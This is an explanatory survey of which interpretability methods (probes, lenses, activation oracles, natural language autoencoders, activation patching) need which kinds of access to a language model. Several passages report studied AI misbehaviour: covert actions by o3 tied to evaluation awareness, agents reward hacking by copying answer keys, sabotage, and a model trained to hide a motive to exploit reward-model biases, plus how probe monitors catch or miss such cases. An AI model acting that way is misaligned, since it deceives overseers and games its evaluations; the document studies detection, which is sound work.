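# Which interpretability methods need which kinds of access to a language model

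## What a model can expose to a researcher

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. With large language models, researchers look at the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, change some of them to see what happens to the output, and train smaller tools that turn the numbers into something a person can read. How much of this they can do depends on who holds the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and inspect every number in it. A closed model such as Anthropic's Claude stays on machines its owner controls, and outsiders reach it through an application programming interface (API), the set of commands the owner chooses to offer. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), most users of the leading closed models get only generated text and, at best, the log-probabilities of a handful of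 likely next words.

Many other interfaces fall between these two cases. A model's owner could let researchers read internal values but not change them, or let researchers change the values but see only the resulting text. Interpretability methods differ in which of these operations they need, and understanding the operations requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

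Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The truth is the" as an example with the smallest Llama 3.1 model. This section follows the prompt's last token, "the".

The model first looks up the token's embedding, a vector that in this model has 4,096 numbers and is the same wherever the token occurs. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later block adds its output. The model has 32 layers, and each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. One layer performs the update

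x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

where x(l) is the vector that enters layer l. Both blocks work on a rescaled copy of the stream, and the MLP block takes its copy after attention has made its addition.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token "the", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every token so far, including "the" itself. The comparison produces weights that sum to one, which make up the head's attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. The MLP block processes each token separately. Here, it expands the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, which are called neurons, and then compresses them back to 4,096.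 Some models replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector once more (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. The product is a list of logits, one score z for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and in logarithms it reads

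log p(i) = z(i) − log Σ exp z(j)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token on the basis of these probabilities, the model appends it to the text, and the procedure starts again for the new token. Apart from the rescaling, the vector that reaches the unembedding is a plain sum of the embedding and the outputs of 64 blocks, so a researcher can ask how much each block contributed to a given logit.

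An activation is a vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one place in the network. Examples are the residual vector after layer 16 and the list of neuron values inside that layer's MLP. A hook point is a named place in the network where researchers can read or change an activation. Researchers need interpretability methods because activations, as raw numbers, are opaque to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

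### Backward passes, weights and checkpoints

The computation described so far is a forward pass. A backward pass starts from a metric M, a single number computed from the model's output, such as the logit of "truth" minus the logit of "lie". It applies the chain rule backward through the network to compute how fast M would change with each earlier number. For an activation vector h, the result is a gradient g of the same length, and adding a small vector d to h changes M by about g · d. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every activation and every weight. It needs the intermediate values of the forward pass to be kept in memory, but a server built only to generate text discards most of them.

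The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text, whereas activations differ between texts and between tokens. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point in training. The model a company releases is usually one of many checkpoints.

### Eight forms of access

An access primitive is one elementary operation an interface allows on a model. Eight primitives cover nearly everything that interpretability methods require.

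1. Sampling: the user sends text and receives generated text. Interfaces differ even here. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model described in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), researchers removed passages of the model's written reasoning about being under evaluation, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Standard APIs do not let a user edit the reasoning in this way.
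2. Logprobs: the user receives the log-probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, either all of them or the top few. In the softmax formula the sum over the vocabulary is the same for every token, so the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two logits. An interface that returns both tokens' logprobs is therefore enough to compute the "truth" minus "lie" metric, provided the owner has not altered the values.
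3. Read access: the user obtains activations, or a value computed from them, without changing the run.
4. Write access: the user replaces or alters activations during a forward pass and sees what follows.
5. Gradient access: the user obtains the derivative of a chosen output number with respect to activations, inputs or weights.
6. Bulk export: read access at a scale of millions to billions of tokens, enough to train new tools on the activations. At 16-bit precision one residual vector from the small Llama model takes up about 8 kilobytes, and a billion of them take up about 8 terabytes.
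7. Weights: the user holds the matrices themselves and can compute with them directly.
8. Checkpoints: the user can run or examine versions of the model from earlier in training. Outside evaluators have seldom had this. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often worked on the final checkpoint alone until recently, shortly before release.

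Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can perform the first six operations themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite one terabyte of GPU memory as the requirement just to run a model with 530 billion weights. A finished model's weights also do not include a record of its training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds open weights sufficient for many interpretability questions, but questions about how the training data affected a model often require checkpoints or the data as well.

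### Four settings that qualify each form

An offer of "read access" is vague on its own. An example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues shows what a precise offer has to specify. They set three chosen neurons in one MLP block of the Llama model to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

To run that experiment, a researcher needs component-level access, meaning hook points for individual heads, attention patterns, neurons or experts. An interface that covers only the residual stream doesn't let the researcher select the three neurons. Some components are hard to expose even when the model's owner is willing. For example, the fast attention routines on many servers never store the attention pattern.

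The experiment also needs access to the last token position. A model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill, and then generates new tokens one at a time, a phase called decode. An interface might return activations only for the prompt, or only for the final token, and a method that follows information from an early word to a later one would then lack the activations it needs.

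The third setting is volume. A few hundred prompts would be enough for the neuron experiment and many others. Bulk export differs from ordinary read access only in scale. Shared services ration volume. For example, *eDIF* (2025), a European project for remote interpretability research, plans time slots or GPU quotas for each user.

Finally, systems differ in where the researcher's code runs. In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, the researcher writes ordinary Python, and the NNsight library converts it into a graph of operations and sends that graph to a server, NDIF, which already has the model in memory. The server inserts these operations into the model's forward pass. "Getters" carry values from the model into the researcher's code, which gives read access, and "setters" carry values back, which gives write access. The server returns only the values that the researcher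 has marked for saving. Petals, a peer-to-peer system, also offers read and write access, but for any custom change it must send the activations themselves to the researcher and back before the model can continue.

### Why the forms do not make a ladder

The kinds of access to a model do not form a ranking in which each level includes everything beneath it, though policy documents tend to present them that way. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives two counterexamples. The first is ablation, which suppresses a part of the model by setting its output to zero or to its average value. A user can request an ablation and observe the change in behaviour without seeing the original value, so write access does not require read access to the activations. The second is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property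 of the text or of the model's state. A server can train the probe and return its predictions without releasing the activations.

The same method extends to gradients. A server could multiply each activation by its gradient and return one score per attention head, without releasing any vectors. One of the twelve researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed made a similar suggestion, that outsiders could map where in a model a computation happens without knowing the numbers involved. Another was more pessimistic, because any such map reveals how many components the model has and how large they are.

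In a May 2026 proposal, Apollo Research asks AI companies for intermediate activations and "steerable endpoints" as separate kinds of access. A steerable endpoint would let an outside evaluator run a model while the company's steering suppresses the model's internal representations of being tested, and it would not have to return any activations.

Some forms of access provide others. The weights provide most of the other forms, as described above, and Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights, which is one security reason for withholding activations. Levels of access can also be ranked reasonably well within a single primitive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests auditors with access to progressively more of a model's internal representations and finds only marginal gains from the additional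 access. In lie detection, most of the benefit came at the last hidden layer. These levels differ only in which hook points an auditor can read, so the results don't show what an auditor gains from write access or gradients. The language-model test also covers only one audit objective, on benchmark data.

### Three taxonomies, 2023 to 2026

Bucknall and Trager made the first detailed inventory of the kinds of access a researcher can have to a model in October 2023. It has five categories: sampling, fine-tuning (further training on new data), inspecting internals, modifying internals, and a "meta" category for training data, checkpoints, families of related models and documentation. They also counted what researchers had used in 66 safety papers, which they found through a search in April 2023. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models built by the researchers' own organisation,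 9 studied open-source models and 2 used a mixture. None relied on an API alone, whereas 5 of the 15 evaluation papers did. The search began with the publications of five AI labs, so the 14 probably overstates the share of in-house work in the field. The absence of API-only interpretability papers is easier to trust, because commercial APIs did not return activations.

The count and much of the commentary around it are now out of date. One interviewee said that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models. Bucknall and Trager left internals out of the research API they recommended, saying that internals were sensitive and the methods were new. But by 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were using an interpretability tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The inventory has held up better, and its entries for "custom function insertion" anticipate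 servers that run a user's code. Other parts of it are coarse. It defines gradients only with respect to weights, although many methods need them with respect to activations. It also puts neuron values and attention patterns in a single entry and omits token positions and volume.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets an auditor query the model and see its outputs, grey-box access gives limited internal information, and white-box access gives the full system. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers materials such as documentation and data. It also adds a useful intermediate category, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. Its example of an early step towards de facto white-box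 access is OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which changed the model's weights for customers without showing them the weights.

The scheme served an argument about audits, which did not require separating reading a model's internals from writing to them, or either from gradients. For interpretability, this is a serious defect. Casper and colleagues count neuron activations as possible grey-box information, yet their table of techniques marks mechanistic interpretability as impossible under grey-box access. The grey column probably stands for interfaces that return output probabilities, the example they single out.

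Later writers differ even more in what they mean by "grey-box" and "black-box". In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access can mean that the model returns the probability of its output along with the text. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not to model internals. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) gives its auditor full next-token distributions and calls that black-box access. A reader who sees one of these terms in an audit report therefore learns little about which methods the auditor could have used.

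*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the black-, grey- and white-box categories and builds three access levels on them, AL1 to AL3, partly to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The levels also cover how much an evaluator learns about the model and how long the evaluation lasts, which earlier schemes treated lightly or not at all. The treatment of internals is still rough. The paper lists viewing activations as a grey-box method but leaves it out of AL2, the grey-box level. A single white-box entry covers viewing and changing activations, gradients and logits. Checkpoints count as black-box because the evaluator only samples from them.

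| Form of access | Bucknall and Trager | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sampling | Black-box | Black-box |
| Logprobs | Sampling | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Read access | Inspecting | Grey-box or white-box | Grey-box in part, white-box in full |
| Write access | Modifying | White-box | White-box |
| Gradient access | Inspecting, for weights only | White-box | White-box |
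| Bulk export | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Weights | Inspecting and modifying | White-box | No separate entry |
| Checkpoints | Meta | Outside-the-box, in one example | Black-box |

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. That may no longer be true. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. He judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

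A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has since fixed part of the scheme. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) keeps the three levels but gives reading and writing of internals separate rows, and it places partial access to selected activations at AL2. Fine-tuning counts as writing and also starts at AL2, but full access to the weights starts at AL3, so an evaluator at AL2 may change weights without being allowed to see all of them. The table has no separate row for gradients.

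## Methods that only read activations

Most of the methods in this section can be run with partial access to selected activations, which the Royal United Services Institute taskforce places at its middle level of access. They take activations as input and return a score, a list of likely words, a list of active features or a passage of English. Several also need something besides activations to build the tool or make its output readable, which an activations-only interface may not provide.

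### Probes

A linear probe takes an activation x and computes a score

s = w · x + b

where w is a vector of the same length as x and b is a single number. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the text has some property, for example that a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. To find w and b, a researcher collects prompts with known labels, reads one activation for each, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The gradients in this fitting concern only w and b, so the language model runs forward and never backward.

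A difference-of-means probe skips the fitting:

w = (mean of x over positive examples) − (mean of x over negative examples)

It needs only two averages from the model, and a server could compute both without releasing any single activation.

The amounts of data are small. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labelled prompts and reads the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of each prompt. In a model of width 8,192, with two bytes per number, the training set takes up 2,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 33 MB.

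Once the probe w exists, the server can store it and return only the score s. However, a user who may submit any w can still recover the activations. If w has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the score is one entry of the vector x, so 8,192 such queries on the same prompt, each with the 1 in a different position, recover all of x. The model's owner can make this harder by training the probe on the server from the user's labels, as in Bucknall and Trager's example, or by returning only a yes or no.

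### Probes as monitors

A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. This makes probes attractive for monitoring live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

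All the designs read one layer in the middle of the model, at every token of the prompt. The simplest averages the linear score over the n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ w · x(j)

Averaging activations across tokens works poorly on long prompts. A 50-token request for an exploit inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code contributes one part in 18,000 to the average. An attention probe replaces the plain average with a learned weighted average, but this helped less than one might expect. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

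| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
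| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Training on long prompts produced the best probe in this table, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The windowed probe performs almost as well after training only on short prompts.

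The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model that reads the same prompt. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts brought the error below that of either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. Every classifier in the table missed at least a fifth of the disguised attacks.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to agents that earn their reward through a shortcut, such as copying an answer key. The researchers found a difference-of-means direction using simple synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet passages that activate it most strongly, to check that it represents more than a quirk of those examples. One of these passages is about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests.

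Goodfire tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agentic benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. These figures use a broad definition of reward hacking, with examples that include reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a solution from memory. Goodfire's probes caught cases that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a similar result for sabotage, with probes outperforming every text monitor that read only a model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. It also reports that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

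A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will be useful as an alarm. One common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which an AUROC of 0.998 did not show that a monitor had identified malicious content. In another case, a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could reduce an agent's success once people acted on its warnings. Updates to the model can also make a monitor out of date, so its operator needs continued read access to check it.

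### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that an activation contains enough information to work out the label, but not that the model uses that information. For example, a probe might recover whether the first word of a prompt had a capital letter even if nothing later in the network depends on it. This is the main objection to probing, and it applies in some form to every method that only reads activations.

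There is also a risk that the probe does the work itself. With enough parameters and few enough examples, it can memorise the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task for grammar, each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it throughout the data. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them, so the comparison

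selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

gives an idea of how much of the accuracy comes from the activations. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is one reason to prefer simple probes.

This check has a weakness too, because each word keeps the same random label, and activations usually carry information about which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probing method that reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure, the method was the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

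Controls are more convincing when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position so that position is equally informative for the probe and its control. All 50 probes still scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

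Even a perfect control can't show whether the model uses the information found in its activations. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which requires write access. A monitor can rely on a pattern that merely correlates with cyberattacks, as long as the correlation holds in deployment, but a correlation isn't enough to explain why a model acted as it did.

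### Logit lens and tuned lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes the residual vector h after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it had come out of the last one:

lens logits = norm(h) · U

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and U is its unembedding matrix. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating this for each layer shows how the prediction develops.

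The logit lens needs more than read access to h, because norm and U are part of the weights. In the small Llama model, U has 4,096 × 128,000 entries (about 524 million) and takes up roughly one gigabyte. If the model's owner shares activations but not weights, users can apply the logit lens only if the server applies norm and U for them. It would make sense for the server to return only the top few tokens, since a full set of logits has about 31 times as many numbers as the activation it came from.

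The lens also works badly on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. An earlier fix, which runs the model's last block on h before decoding, helped only partly and requires either that block's weights or write access to feed h into it.

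Belrose and colleagues instead train a small correction for each layer, a matrix A and a vector c:

tuned lens logits = norm(A h + c) · U

Training adjusts A and c to bring the lens's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The final probabilities serve as labels, so training needs no annotation, and learning facts that the model's own prediction leaves out would not reduce the loss. The gradient of this loss passes back through U, the normalisation and A, and stops at h, which is a fixed input. Training a tuned lens therefore needs no backward pass through the model's blocks, except in a version that keeps the last block, where the gradient has to pass through that block.

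Training the correction takes far more data than training a probe. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Exporting that many residual vectors from the small Llama model would take about 540 gigabytes per layer. A server could avoid the export by training the correction while it processes the text and discarding each activation after use.

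A lens trained on one model seems to work well on fine-tuned versions of that model. When a lens trained on LLaMA 13B was combined with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 13B, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

### Existing dictionaries and comparisons between models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Training one takes bulk export, but applying a finished one is as simple as applying many probes at once. In the basic design, the encoder computes

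f = ReLU(W x + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Most entries of f are zero, and the others say which features are active and how strongly. The researcher needs activations from the same hook point the SAE was trained on. A server that holds the encoder could return only the numbers of the active features and their strengths.

Those numbers can't be interpreted without labels, which come from looking at the texts that activate each feature most. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards only reconstruction, so unreadable features would score just as well. A label can also predict where a feature is active but describe only something correlated with it, which is the same objection raised against probes.

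With read access to two models, a researcher can compare their activations. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, the researcher can run both on the same text and subtract the activations token by token. The difference reflects the fine-tuning more than the text. Subtraction makes no sense for unrelated models, whose activation vectors may not even have the same length. Instead, the researcher can compute the similarity between the activations for every pair of prompts within each model, then compare the two resulting tables. With 2,000 prompts, each table has four million entries, and a server could return the table instead of the activations.

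### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, collect one or more vectors v from a target model and write a prompt for the oracle. The prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder token for each vector, and a question such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, they add each vector to the residual stream h at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

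h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This step writes to the oracle. The target only has to supply v, so using an oracle takes no more than read access.

Building an oracle also requires the target's weights, because the oracle starts as a copy of the target. Karvonen and colleagues train this copy with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices beside them. They use about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no classification questions, and predictions of the tokens just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B, so anyone who has the weights needs little compute to build an oracle.

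In one test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. At uncovering hidden instructions, it scored 59% to the earlier method's 52%. Across four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method with access to internals, and on three of the tasks they also matched or beat the best method that only used prompts. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an oracle the difference between a base model's activations and a fine-tuned model's. Even when the prompt was harmless, the oracle could identify that the fine-tuned model had been trained on risky financial advice.

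An oracle's correct answer may be weak evidence about the target's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text, as any reader could. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rephrasing a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%.

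Newer oracles also need the interface to return more activations. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer of the target model for up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript. For the small Llama model, a full 2,048 tokens would be about 540 megabytes, more than 16 times the size of the probe training set above.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and an auditor may not know what to ask. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes an activation without one, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It has two parts. The verbaliser is a full copy of the target model that receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages and tries to produce the original activation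 from them. If h is the activation, z the text and R the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that starting from plain copies of the target model works poorly, because the verbaliser has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. They therefore begin with supervised training on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text and summarises what a language model might be attending to at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

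The next stage trains the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, which is necessary because the reconstruction error has no derivative with respect to a choice of words. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each is minus its reconstruction error. Training then makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style, since a low reconstruction error doesn't require readable English.

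The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always returns the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. This fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

The target supplies activations, and no gradients pass through it at any point. A user of a finished NLA needs only one activation vector per description. But both parts of the NLA start as copies of the target's weights, so an outsider who can only read activations can't build one by the published method. The owner of a closed model also can't release a finished NLA without largely exposing the model, because the verbaliser is a lightly modified version of the whole model. The practical option is for the owner to run the NLA as a service and return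 the text.

Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training included made-up documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the common cause of odd behaviours such as putting chocolate in recipes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with NLAs but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without NLAs, even when they had other interpretability tools.

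This is a real improvement on a low baseline, but it depended on details that an outsider with read-only access would not control. The NLA started from the weights of the model with the hidden motive, and those weights may have given it some information about the motive. The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

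### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's description of a text on Korean historical records included a source that doesn't appear in the text. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other means.

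*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet a separate language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore carry information about the activation, but a reader can't rely on individual sentences in them. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

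The training objective allows this combination. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description is enough to identify the activation, and a false description can also identify it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on one released NLA, using its own reconstructor as the judge. An activation's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The test also assumed that the NLA's original description was true, which the figures from Lek and colleagues make doubtful.

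Further training can fix some of this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This raised accuracy substantially, but continuing it for longer made the descriptions vague. They also found that Qwen3-8B was better at naming a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did well from the essay alone, so the benefit of NLA descriptions may shrink as auditors improve.

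Results are weaker for questions about how a model would respond if its prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asks a language model to predict a target model's response to an altered prompt, and lets it consult oracles, NLAs or SAEs under read-only access. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar test in which several such tools, including NLAs, gave no improvement over reading the transcript. They suggest that activations may carry little information about behaviour in situations the model is not in. Anyone who can prompt the target can answer such a question directly by changing the prompt and running the model again.

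## Methods that change activations during a run

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. It copies an activation from one run into another and measures how much a chosen metric changes.

### Activation patching step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with two prompts about the locations of landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the altered prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The metric M is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

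1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store its activations and record M(clean).
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record M(altered).
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but replace the activation at one hook point with the stored one from the clean run. Record M(patched).
4. Repeat step 3 for each hook point of interest.

The normalised effect of a patch is

effect = (M(patched) − M(altered)) / (M(clean) − M(altered))

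An effect of 0 means the patch left M unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose M is 4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the altered one. The researcher patches the residual stream at the last token of the landmark's name after layer 20, and M rises to 2.6. The effect is 5.6 / 7 = 0.8, so this one vector accounts for most of the difference in M between the two prompts. If the same patch after layer 60 gives an effect of only 0.1, attention has probably moved the information to another token by then.

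A full map takes one forward pass for each layer at each token, so a model with 80 layers and a prompt of 50 tokens needs 80 × 50 = 4,000 passes. Storing the clean activations takes only about 66 MB, at a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number. A patch has no effect on earlier layers or earlier tokens, so a server can reuse those parts of the altered run, which reduces the computation for the whole map to about a quarter. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a coarser map, with patches at every fifth layer and the second-to-last layer, and replaces all the altered positions together. Attribution patching estimates the whole map at once, but it needs gradients.

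The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, or the positions won't line up. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* limits its patching to misspelled and replaced words and leaves out prompts with missing or extra words. The choice of altered prompt also determines what the experiment can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says the altered prompt essentially defines the task. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum can locate the information about which landmark the prompt mentions, but not the parts of the model that recognise that the sentence calls for a city, because the model uses those parts for both prompts.

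### Five kinds of write

An owner who offers write access might allow only some of the following operations on an activation h.

| Operation | Formula | Method | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to a constant | h ← 0, or h ← mean of h | Ablation | For the mean, a set of sample texts |
| Add a vector | h ← h + αv | Steering | The vector v and a strength α |
| Remove a direction | h ← h − (v · h) v | Directional ablation | A vector v of length 1 |
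| Copy from another run | h ← activation from that run | Activation patching, Patchscopes | A second prompt |
| Apply a function | h ← f(h) | Clamping an SAE feature | The SAE or the user's code |

All five methods can run entirely on the server, so none strictly requires the user to see an activation. In the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, for example, a patching experiment can copy the clean activation into the altered run on the server and return only the metric. The system's one restriction is that the value a user writes can't depend on anything the model computes downstream of that write, so copying an activation from a late layer into an earlier one takes two passes.

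Steering and directional ablation need a vector, often a difference of means. The user can compute this vector locally with read access or have the server compute it. If the interface accepts only fixed values for writes, a user with read access can still apply a function f to an activation h by reading h in one run, computing f(h) locally and writing the result in a second run. This works for a prompt, but during generation it requires an exchange with the server for every new token.

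Adding these operations to a serving system is feasible. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, a plug-in for the open-source serving engine vLLM, includes a component for steering.

Clamping an SAE feature looks like the most demanding operation in the table, but for many SAEs it comes down to adding a vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual procedure. The SAE's reconstruction x̂ of an activation x leaves an error e = x − x̂. The researcher changes the strength of feature number j from z(j) to a chosen value α, rebuilds the activation from the edited features and adds e back. Without e, the model would also lose everything the SAE fails to reconstruct. Since the decoder is linear, the unchanged features cancel out, and the result is

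x(new) = x + (α − z(j)) · d(j)

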